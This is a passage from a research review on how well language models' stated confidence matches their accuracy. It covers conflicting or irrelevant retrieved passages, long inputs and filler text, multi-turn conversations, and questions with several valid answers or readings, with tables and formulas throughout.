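| With two related passages | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| With two counterfactual passages | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Counterfactual passages harmed calibration by far the most. On the two question sets that Liu and colleagues examined most closely, these passages raised ECE by 31.6 percentage points for Llama and 35.1 for the DeepSeek model. Mean confidence stayed close to its level with the supporting passage alone, so almost all of the increase came from lower accuracy.

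Losing accuracy is understandable here, since two of the three passages were false. The calibration failure is that confidence didn't drop to reflect the disagreement. A reader given three different answers, with no other reason to prefer one, should be about one-third sure of each. One question asked for the home planet of Maggie's father in *The Simpsons*. The supporting passage gave Rigel VII, and the other two gave Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8. Llama noted the conflict in its written reasoning but still chose Omicron Persei 8 with 80% confidence.

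Confidence also stopped separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs near 0.5. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, Llama's AUROC was 0.29 when the supporting passage came first or second, so its wrong answers usually had higher confidence than its right ones. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so both false passages had to support it. Their agreement may have made the model more confident in that answer.

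Irrelevant passages had a smaller effect on ECE, but they did raise the models' mean confidence. This happened both when the two added passages had no bearing on the question and when they were related but useless. Liu and colleagues suggest that more text creates false certainty. Suggestibility may also contribute, since *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reports that models are more suggestible about claims on which they are less accurate.

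Llama behaved differently when the supporting passage was missing. Given only irrelevant passages, it was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.27, but its confidence still gave a fair indication of which answers were right. Its AUROC was 0.74, higher than with the supporting passage alone. With only counterfactual passages, ECE reached 0.78 and AUROC fell to 0.42. The counterfactual result is partly due to the passages themselves, since a reader who doesn't know the answer and sees only false sources has little chance of noticing that they are false.

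Calibration was also poor with natural search results. Liu and colleagues gave four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the top three Wikipedia passages from each of two search systems, and average ECE ranged from 0.41 to 0.58. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, Llama's ECE was 0.57 with one search system and 0.59 with the other, compared with 0.07 when it saw only the supporting passage, 0.23 with purely irrelevant passages and 0.33 with purely related ones. Real search results may therefore mislead models in ways that the artificial passages don't. But stated confidence was still better calibrated with retrieved passages than without any, so the results don't justify turning retrieval off.

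These figures apply to small models. The researchers left out larger and closed ones, partly because they also wanted to train the models to handle noisy passages. They also counted a response as right if it contained the correct answer anywhere, even alongside conflicting answers. If such responses were common, the models were more overconfident than reported.

### What confidence responds to

Larger models don't necessarily share the pattern. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, two models that are now old but much larger than 8 billion parameters. They varied the text that came with each question and recorded stated confidence and accuracy. On SciQ, the set of science questions, the averages were:

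| Text given with the question | GPT-3.5 Turbo: confidence | Accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 67.0% | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supporting text | 94.3% | 84.1% | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Irrelevant text instead | 71.4% | 53.0% | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Conflicting text instead | 82.7% | 57.2% | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Supporting text plus negated sentences | 94.5% | 84.7% | 97.7% | 90.5% |

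The irrelevant text was the supporting text for another question in the same dataset. It lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence by 14 points compared with no text. Irrelevant passages raised confidence in the NOVA experiment, but there Liu and colleagues put them next to a passage that contained the answer, whereas Kim and colleagues removed the supporting text. Confidence seems to fall when a model finds no answer in the text, and to rise with the amount of surrounding text when it has found one.

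Kim and colleagues judged the models by Bayesian epistemology, a theory of how evidence should change degrees of belief. Under this theory, irrelevant evidence should leave confidence unchanged, so they counted the drop as a failure. Calibration instead requires confidence to match accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy and average confidence both fell by 14 points, so its overconfidence stayed at 18 points. But its confidence didn't fall on the right questions. ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.26 while the average gap stayed the same, so the model became more overconfident on some groups of answers and less so on others.

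On TriviaQA, adding irrelevant text raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.035 to 0.125, even though its mean confidence stayed within 2 points of its accuracy.

Kim and colleagues found that irrelevant text changed confidence and accuracy less when it came from a different field than the question, such as arithmetic explanations beside a science question. Text is more distracting when it looks as if it might contain the answer.

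Conflicting text replaced the supporting sentences with sentences that contradicted them. On SciQ, it lowered GPT-4o's confidence and accuracy by about 5 points each. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 10 points of accuracy but only 2 of confidence. GPT-3.5 Turbo's worst result was on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems that it mostly failed when it had no worked solution to read. Conflicting text, in this case a wrong solution, raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. Irrelevant text raised its confidence on the same problems by less than 3 points.

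The last row of the SciQ table comes closest to the counterfactual condition in NOVA, because both mix true and false statements. Confidence hardly changed in either experiment. That was justified for GPT-4o, whose accuracy on SciQ fell by only 1 point, but the two small models lost a large part of their accuracy and should have become much less confident.

Model size may explain part of this difference, but the false text also differed. Kim and colleagues added half as many negated sentences as true ones, and a negated sentence contradicts the right answer without necessarily suggesting another. NOVA used two counterfactual passages for each true one, and each counterfactual passage supported a specific wrong answer. The balance of true and false text is probably not the whole explanation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o held steady on SciQ even with as many negated sentences as true ones.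 But on GSM8K, where the sentences were steps in a calculation, adding negated sentences lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 17 points and its confidence by only 5.

Confidence also depended on how authoritative the text sounded. In another SciQ test, every text contained the right answer, but one version cited a reputable source or gave specific details, while another cited an anonymous post or stayed general. Both models were more confident with the authoritative or detailed version but more accurate with the anonymous or general one. References to recent findings and controlled experiments, by contrast, raised both confidence and accuracy.

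Added text can also make a model underconfident. Some texts gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. On TriviaQA, such text raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 85% to 97%, but its confidence stayed at about 82%, which left it underconfident by 15 points. The tests of GPT-4o used only 200 questions per dataset, so differences of 2 or 3 points in its accuracy could be due to chance, but the larger shifts in GPT-3.5 Turbo's results are harder to attribute to chance.

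### Declining to answer

Many applications never ask for a confidence. They let the model say that it doesn't know, and a model that is too sure of itself will say so too rarely. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, compared how often models declined to answer with and without retrieved text:

| Model | Declined without retrieved text | Declined with retrieved text |
|---|---|---|
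| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this change was appropriate, because the retrieved text often contained the answer and overall accuracy improved. Gemini's drop may be due as much to how it interpreted the instructions as to any change in confidence, because a model that declines every question isn't estimating its chance of answering each one correctly.

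Joren and colleagues sorted the questions by whether the text was sufficient, to find out when models should have declined to answer. Text is sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort the questions, after its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult test cases. The text was insufficient for 55.4% of the questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions require two to four linked facts.

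When the text didn't contain enough information to answer a question, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Claude declined more often than Gemini and GPT-4o, but gave fewer right answers as a result. Declining every time would be too cautious, since the models answered 35% to 62% of these questions correctly. They had sometimes learned the answer in training, and they could guess correctly on yes-or-no questions.

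Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of text makes models more confident. This is still a hypothesis, because they didn't measure confidence when they compared models with and without retrieval. It does fit Liu and colleagues' finding that confidence rose with useless passages.

A later experiment in the same paper tested more directly whether confidence takes the quality of the text into account. The researchers predicted wrong answers with a simple statistical model, a logistic regression with two inputs:

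$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_0 + w_1\hat{p} + w_2 s)}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the model's confidence in its own answer, $s$ is 1 if the text is sufficient and 0 otherwise, and the weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from the data. If confidence already reflected whether the text was sufficient, adding $s$ would make no difference. On HotpotQA, which also requires combining facts, adding $s$ raised accuracy on the questions that the system chose to answer. The gain was more than 10% in places for Gemma 27B, a smaller Google model, and more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the weight on $s$ was zero. Confidence therefore left out useful information about the text in some settings, but not all.

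Text counts as sufficient under this label even if the answer it supports is false, so a check of this kind would not filter out the counterfactual passages in NOVA.

### Frontier models in a crowded folder

The nearest equivalent for 2026 frontier models is an experiment in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Six models acted as financial analysts and searched a folder of invented documents, such as credit memos and committee minutes. The folder held only the documents needed for the question in the clean condition, and the whole collection in the buried condition. Each model attempted each of 41 questions three times per condition.

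Accuracy fell for all six models. It fell least for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 82.9% to 78.9%, and most for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 85.2% to 67.5%. Claude Fable 5, GLM-5.3, Qwen3.8-Max and Muse Spark 1.2 lost between 9 and 13 percentage points.

Sánchez also asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. In the clean condition, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence of at least 90%. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, but 82.9% of the answers were right, so it was overconfident by about 16 points. In the buried condition, 118 answers had a confidence of at least 90%, with a mean of 98.4% and an accuracy of 81.4%. Among answers with at least 90% confidence, the extra documents therefore made little difference to mean confidence or accuracy.

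GPT-5.6 Sol gave the remaining five answers in the buried condition with less than 90% confidence, and only one was right, so it had some ability to tell when it was likely to be wrong. But it gave 22 of its 26 wrong answers with at least 90% confidence.

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence also mostly failed to reflect whether it had finished searching, though this is easy to check. In 25 of the buried attempts, it used up its search budget and had to answer with what it had found. It got 11 of these right, or 44%, compared with 88% when it wasn't forced to answer. At most five of its answers had a confidence below 90%, so at least 20 of these 25 had a confidence of 90% or more.

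The crowded folder adds text and lengthens the search as well as adding distractors. The 123 attempts cover only 41 different questions, so small differences between the conditions may be due to chance. Two of the questions conflict with their source documents, which could account for about 5 of the 16 points of overconfidence in the clean condition. Sánchez also found that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded.

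## Does confidence fall when long inputs make answers worse?

Sánchez's crowded folder both lengthened the input and added competing documents, so we can't tell which lowered accuracy. Other research on long inputs mostly measures accuracy, not confidence. In the closest direct test of confidence, a long stretch of irrelevant text made a model slightly more confident in the same reasoning.

### Accuracy on long documents

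Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, used 172 billion tokens to test 35 open-weight models on questions about documents. A program filled a database with invented facts and used templates to turn them into documents, so every question had a known answer. The models received about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens of these documents. Some questions needed a fact from one document, and others needed facts from several. Trap questions were about things the documents didn't mention, and the right response was to say so.

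Roig tested 26 models at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. All but one lost accuracy, and the median change was a loss of 10.4 points. The exception, Llama 3.2 1B, got less than 30% right at either length. Eleven models also took the test at 200,000 tokens, including these five:

| Model | Accuracy at 32K | At 128K | At 200K | Invented answers to trap questions at 32K | At 128K | At 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
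| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 91.2% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 12.2% | 16.9% | 27.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.5% | 63.9% | 61.6% | 28.7% | 38.8% | 43.3% |
| GLM 4.7 | 86.4% | 83.2% | 57.1% | 17.6% | 10.5% | 46.7% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 71.6% |

These figures are favorable because Roig reports each model's accuracy at each length with the randomness setting and hardware that gave the best result. A model that does well at one length can also do much worse at the next. GLM 4.7 lost only 3 points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then 26 more by 200,000.

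Nineteen of the 26 models invented answers to trap questions more often at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. The median increase was under 3 points, so invented answers explain only a small part of the accuracy lost by a typical model, although Roig attributes much of the loss to them.

### Why invented answers involve confidence

A trap question has no answer in the input. When a model finds nothing that matches a question, either the fact is absent or the model missed it. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly, so when it found nothing, the fact was probably absent and a specific answer was unlikely to be right. It still invented answers to 53% of the trap questions.

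Longer inputs should also lower a model's confidence in the answers it does give. Suppose a user asks Qwen3 Coder 480B equal numbers of single-document and trap questions, and it gives a specific answer to every single-document question. At 32,000 tokens, it got 92.9% of the single-document questions right and invented answers to 12.2% of the trap questions. The share of its specific answers that are right would be

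$$\frac{0.929}{1 + 0.122} \approx 83\%$$

At 200,000 tokens, the two rates were 81.7% and 27.6%, which gives 64%. To stay calibrated, the model would have to lower its average confidence in specific answers by 19 points.

Roig's results don't show whether confidence fell, because they cover only the answers. The models may have stayed confident, or they may have had low confidence and answered anyway. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can do the latter when the way it decides whether to answer favors answering. Asking the model how confident it is in each answer would separate the two explanations, and Roig's documents would suit this test because the correct answers are known.

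### Length or competing content?

A longer document usually contains more names, dates and figures that resemble the right answer. Accuracy could therefore fall because of the length itself or because of these distractors.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argued in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that length alone makes answers worse. On one of their tests, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B dropped from 96% to below 40% within about 7,000 tokens, while its score for retrieving the relevant information fell by only 8%. Accuracy still fell when they masked the added text so that the model couldn't read it but the evidence stayed just as far from the question.

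Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, checked whether masking is a fair way to isolate length. Each test hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a longer text and asked for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral filler, such as random numbers or words, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the right code 96% to 99% of the time. Masking the same filler cut its accuracy to between 48% and 54%. The visible filler barely reduced accuracy, so the masking itself must have caused this loss. Liu attributes it to the long gap that masking leaves in the numbering of positions, which the model never encountered in training.

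Experiments with masked text therefore can't show that length alone does harm, but they don't rule it out, especially for tasks that need reasoning. Liu repeated the masking test on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and two models lost 11 to 18 points with 30,000 masked tokens. The comparison with visible filler went up to only about 4,000 tokens. At that length, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with visible neutral text, 53.9% with masked text and 36.0% with visible blank space. The retrieval result at 32,000 tokens also comes from one small model and an artificial task.

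Other accuracy tests suggest the effect of length depends on the task. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that irrelevant text lowered accuracy markedly on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts, but had little effect on SQuAD, where the answer is in a single passage. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (2026), most models checked facts less accurately with 8,000 or 16,000 tokens than with 2,000, even though the input always contained the evidence. Two Qwen3 models did worst at 4,000 tokens and partly recovered at longer lengths.

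### What competing statements should do to confidence

Liu also replaced the neutral filler with statements in the same form as the evidence, such as codes for other nouns. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Most of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. In shorter texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models tested were right 97% to 100% of the time without such a conflicting statement, and 25% to 52% of the time with at least one.

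Some of this loss is unavoidable. As with the contradictory passages in NOVA, a reader with no reason to prefer one code should split confidence evenly, which gives each code $1/(r+1)$ when there are $r$ rivals. Liu measured the loss as

$$\text{loss} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{short}}}{p_{\text{long}}}$$

where $p_{\text{short}}$ is the probability that the model gives the correct code when there is no added text, and $p_{\text{long}}$ is the probability with it. If the model is nearly certain without added text, an even split gives a loss of $\ln(r+1)$, which is 0.69 for one rival and 1.39 for three. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 1.37 with one rival and 2.48 with three.

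Overconfidence could explain the difference. A model that gave 93% to one of two codes and 7% to the other, and favored the correct code half the time, would have an average loss of 1.37. But the model may also have given some probability to codes that belonged to other nouns. Liu recorded only the probability of the correct code, so the results fit either explanation. Recording the probability of every code in the text would distinguish between them.

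The attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. A language model weights the earlier tokens when it predicts the next one, and the weights add up to 1, so statements similar to the evidence take weight away from it. Liu suggests using the attention on the evidence as a diagnostic, but computing it requires knowing where the evidence is, so it wouldn't tell a user whether to trust an answer.

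### Filler that changes individual answers

Neutral filler can change many answers without changing average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words (random strings of three to eight letters) in front of exam and trivia questions. They asked eight models each question 20 times without filler and 20 times with it, using ten different fillers. The models ran with reasoning turned off or, if that was impossible, at the lowest reasoning setting.

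For each question $i$, the researchers computed $\Delta_i$, the accuracy with filler minus the accuracy without it. Averaging $\Delta_i$ lets gains and losses cancel out, so they also averaged its size:

$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

To capture the harm, they took the tenth of questions with the largest drops and averaged those drops. Both measures would be above zero by chance alone, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. The researchers estimated this chance level from the answers without filler and subtracted it. These are the results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions:

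| Model | Accuracy without filler | Average change (points) | Instability (points) | Average drop in the worst-hit tenth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.3% | −0.9 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54.5% | +0.6 | 6.6 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
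| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4% | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

The researchers also used MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), SimpleQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Average accuracy changed by less than 1 point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and question set. The largest drop in any worst-hit tenth was 53.2 points, for Mistral Large 3. GPT-5.5 was the most consistently stable model, and its largest such drop was 12.2 points, on GPQA-Diamond.

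Filler affected different questions in different models. On MMLU-Pro and SimpleQA, the correlation between two models' changes averaged zero, so a developer can't test one model to find out which questions filler will affect in another. Filler was no more likely to affect questions that judges marked as ambiguous than the rest.

Length is only part of the explanation. Just ten tokens of pseudo-words changed some answers. On the worst-hit questions, the damage stopped growing after 100 tokens for GPT-5.5 but kept growing up to 10,000 for GPT-5.4. Random web pages and unrelated earlier questions had similar effects. Step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's average drop on its worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 to 6.4 points, but more reasoning didn't remove the problem in GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

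### Could uncertainty predict the changes?

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang also checked whether a model's uncertainty without filler predicts the effect of adding filler. They define uncertainty on a question as $s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the probability that the model answers correctly, so uncertainty is highest when the model is right half the time.

Uncertainty correlated at 0.66 with the size of the change when both were measured on the same attempts, but at only 0.21 when they were measured on separate attempts. The lower figure is more reliable because chance variation in shared attempts affects both quantities. Uncertainty barely predicted whether filler would help or hurt. Users also could not see this measure of uncertainty, since computing it requires grading repeated answers.

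Standard calibration metrics could miss these changes even when researchers score each condition separately, because opposite errors within the filler condition cancel out. Suppose filler raises a model's chance of being right from 60% to 90% on one question and lowers it from 60% to 30% on another, while its confidence stays at 60% on both. Its ECE is still zero, and its Brier score stays at 0.24, although it would fall to 0.15 if confidence followed the changes. To find such errors, researchers need to ask the same question many times in each condition.

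### Confidence in the same reasoning

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, came closest to measuring confidence on a long input directly. They first tested accuracy by putting 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before olympiad-level math problems. Accuracy fell for all five models, by amounts ranging from 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash Preview to 9.8 points for gpt-oss-120b. Visible, irrelevant text therefore harmed reasoning, although it barely affected retrieval in Liu's experiment. Replacing the plays with mathematical lemmas and proofs made almost no difference for the two models tested that way.

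The models also reasoned less. The average length of gpt-oss-120b's reasoning fell from 24,180 tokens to 11,876. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, most of the reduction in Qwen3-32B's reasoning came after the model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work.

To test confidence, the researchers took Qwen3-32B's written reasoning on MATH-500, removed the last 64 tokens and had the model rate its partial solution. It chose from ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each with a stated range of probabilities. The reasoning stayed the same while the filler in front of the problem changed. This is how often the model chose "Almost certain":

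| How the model produced the reasoning | Rated without filler | With 128 tokens of filler | With 16,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without filler | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With long filler | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

Shakespeare's plays contain no evidence about whether a solution is right, so these ratings should not have risen. If anything, they should have fallen, because long filler lowered accuracy in other models.

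The rise in confidence was small, though. The model nearly always chose either "Highly likely" (80% to 90%) or "Almost certain" (90% to 100%), and moving 28% of the ratings up one step adds only about 3 percentage points to average confidence. When the researchers asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model mostly answered 98 or 99, and the share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%.

The higher confidence may have been justified. Rodionov and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with accuracy, and MATH-500 is easy for recent models. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a much smaller model, solved 95.2% of the problems without filler and 93.2% with it. If Qwen3-32B did about as well, "Almost certain" was a reasonable rating for most of its solutions. The experiment shows that irrelevant text can raise stated confidence, but not that it made calibration worse.

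The change in confidence may still matter if it makes a model stop checking too early. Qwen3-32B reasoned with filler text in the prompt, then rewrote the last 64 tokens of that reasoning. It finished 21% of the time without filler and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of filler. With the filler, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. Forcing a further check helped, but less with the filler present. After the researchers added an instruction to check everything again, Gemma 4 31B got 68.3% of the olympiad problems right with the filler and 71.8% after they removed it.

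Evidence on discrimination is also limited. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) tests an uncertainty score based on a model's internal activations. The score gets 0 if it ranks answers no better than chance and 100 if it ranks them perfectly. For Mistral 7B, it got 59.6 on questions about scientific papers but 38.5 on NarrativeQA, where 13.3% of the inputs exceeded the model's limit of about 32,000 tokens. Llama and Qwen models also had their lowest results on NarrativeQA, but the drop was smaller. The question sets differ in more than length, so length may not be the only cause.

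Calibration scores for newer models cover inputs of up to about 20,000 tokens. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found an ECE of 0.13 for GPT-6 Sol without reasoning and 0.05 for the decision model Jev. Both got just under 80% right. These scores pool short and long inputs, so they could hide poor calibration on the long ones.

### Long conversations

A conversation also makes the input longer, but new turns can add useful information. *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of four open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen2.5 7B and 72B) as they received one hint after another. In one game, the models guessed a city at every turn from clues about its continent, climate and so on, and the researchers estimated their confidence in each guess.

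The researchers grouped the guesses by how far each conversation had progressed, measured the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps. Llama 3.1 70B guessed the city correctly 18.6% of the time. Its average gap was 66 points for stated confidence, 57 for agreement between samples and 80 for P(True), the probability that the model calls its own answer true. The gap was only 5 points when the researchers instead asked whether the hints were enough to establish the answer. That question worked less well for Qwen2.5 72B, which had a gap of 28 points on the same game.

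Accuracy generally rose with each hint, so later turns were easier than earlier ones. These large gaps therefore don't show that calibration gets worse as a conversation grows.

A second experiment came closer to isolating the effect of length. The researchers replaced the latest hint with an empty exchange, in which the model asked whether this was a valid hint and the user said yes. In the city game, this raised P(True) from 74% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 67% for Qwen2.5 72B, although the exchange contained no information about the city. In a version of Twenty Questions, P(True) fell by about 4 points on average. Stated confidence moved by at most about 5 points in either direction in both games. An extra turn had no consistent effect on confidence, but one empty exchange is a weak test of how a long conversation would affect it.

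The format of the conversation also affected stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues put all the hints into a single summary, accuracy changed little on average, but Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence in the city game rose from 81% to 88%.

### Does calibration decay?

Hu and colleagues write that calibration "erodes over long interactions", with confidence staying high while a model loses access to what was said earlier. They cite four works. One, the study of hints by Zhang and colleagues, measured confidence but found poor calibration rather than a decline with length. Hu and colleagues use the other three as evidence that models lose information from the middle of long inputs, fail to recover from wrong turns and contradict earlier statements. These failures would worsen calibration if confidence stayed high, but they don't show that it does.

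Calibration can improve or worsen over a long task. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents had a lower ECE at the end of long tasks than halfway through. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026), the ECE of raw token probabilities rose from about 0.2 near the start of long answers to above 0.5 near the end. For conversations, *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) proposes measuring calibration at each turn, given everything said so far. Detecting a decline this way would require questions of equal difficulty at early and late turns, since hints that make the later questions easier could hide it.

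## What happens to confidence when a question has several answers or readings?

A model's sampled answers to a question can disagree even when it can answer correctly, as when it is asked for any prime number below ten. They can also disagree when the question has several readings. Most of the evidence is from open-weight models with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and most experiments measure discrimination, or something close to it, rather than calibration.

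### Why answers vary

The simplest reason a model's answers vary is that it doesn't know the right one. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) give the example of asking which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack. Only insulin is right, so a model that varies its answer is unsure of the fact. But if someone asks for a medication that treats type 2 diabetes, metformin and the sulfonylureas are both right, so the model's answers could vary even if it knows this.

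A question can also leave out something that determines the answer, by accident or because someone wrote it to mislead. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, give the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, so there is only one right answer once the user says which film they mean.

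Researchers often classify both the medication question and the film question as aleatoric uncertainty. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Don't You Know?* that the two need different responses. A system should offer several medications for the first and ask which film the user means for the second. For the hormone question, it should look up the answer or decline to give one. A single confidence score doesn't indicate which response is appropriate.

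### What counts as a right answer?

The probability of being right needs a new definition when there are several right answers. If a user asks for the name of one princess in *Frozen*, both "Elsa" and "Anna" are right, and a well-informed model should be certain of either. Its confidence in an answer $a$ should be the probability that $a$ belongs to the set $A$ of right answers:

$$\text{confidence in } a = P(a \in A)$$

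When a question has several right answers, a model's confidences that each one is correct can add up to more than 1. The probabilities that the model writes each answer have to be lower, because they can't total more than 1. Goloburda and colleagues consider a model that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ right answers. Each answer gets probability $1/N$, so the usual uncertainty score, the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, is $\ln N$. With four right answers, the score is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), even though the model always answers correctly.

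When a question has several readings, the probability of being right depends on which one the user had in mind:

$$P(a \text{ is right}) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \text{ is right} \mid r)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $r$ runs over its readings. A model that knows both *Jungle Book* films and thinks the question is equally likely to mean either one should be 50% confident in "Sterling Holloway". That confidence should rise to 100% if the grader accepts an answer to either reading.

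When a question has more than one reading, a model's score can depend heavily on which reading the grader accepts. *FinInteract* (Wang, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) includes 173 questions about company accounts that each have two defensible answers. Meta's operating income for 2023, for example, was $46.75 billion for the whole company but $62.87 billion for its Family of Apps segment. For each question, the paper records the reading that the user intended and a default reading that a non-expert might assume. The same GPT-4o answers were 37.0% correct by the default reading and 12.1% correct by the intended one. If GPT-4o had stated an average confidence of 37%, it would have looked well calibrated by the default reading and overconfident by about 25 percentage points by the intended one.

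Ordinary benchmarks hide this problem because they store only one answer per question. When Wang and colleagues showed annotators only a question and the relevant passage, 66% of the recorded answers followed the default reading.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Tomov and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong. Let $p^*(y)$ be the true probability of answer $y$ and $p(y)$ the probability that the model gives it, after grouping answers with the same meaning. Then

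$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the entropy of the true distribution, which no model can reduce. It is zero when only one answer is right and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. The epistemic part is the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which ProbabilityBench also uses.

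For the *Frozen* question, Tomov and colleagues found 188 passages in Wikipedia that supported Elsa and 91 that supported Anna, a split of 0.67 to 0.33. Suppose a model answers in exactly these proportions. Its epistemic uncertainty still depends on what the true distribution is:

| True split between Elsa and Anna | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 to 0.33 | 0.63 nats | 0 | 0.63 nats |
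| Only Elsa is right | 0 | 0.40 nats | 0.40 nats |
| Only Anna is right | 0 | 1.11 nats | 1.11 nats |

The figure of 0.40 is $-\ln 0.67$, and 1.11 is $-\ln 0.33$. The model's answers are identical in all three cases, with an entropy of 0.63 nats, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell whether the model has learned the facts.

### Why entropy works when only one answer is right

When a question has one right answer, aleatoric uncertainty is zero and epistemic uncertainty is $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. High entropy means that no answer has a high probability, including the right one. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four answers, its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1.39 nats.

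Low entropy is less conclusive, because a model can be consistently wrong. Tomov and colleagues prove that this can't happen often if the model does well on average. Suppose that on 80% of questions a model puts at least 90% of its probability on one answer, and that its epistemic uncertainty averages 0.2 nats over all questions. Each time the favored answer is wrong, the right one has a probability of at most 10%, which means an epistemic uncertainty of at least 2.3 nats. The share of these confident answers that are wrong is then at most

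$$\frac{0.2}{2.3 \times 0.8} \approx 11\%$$

Neither argument holds when several answers may be right. A model can have high entropy because it has correctly spread its probability across the valid answers, or low entropy because it has given too little probability to some of them.

To prove this in general, let $p$ be any distribution a model predicts over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals $p$, epistemic uncertainty is zero. If only the model's least likely answer is right, epistemic uncertainty is at least $\ln K$, because $p$ gives that answer a probability of at most $1/K$. Any score computed from $p$ alone is the same in both cases.

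Comparing several models doesn't solve the problem either. Three models disagree as much as possible when each assigns all its probability to a different answer. But if all three answers are equally right, the average of their predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

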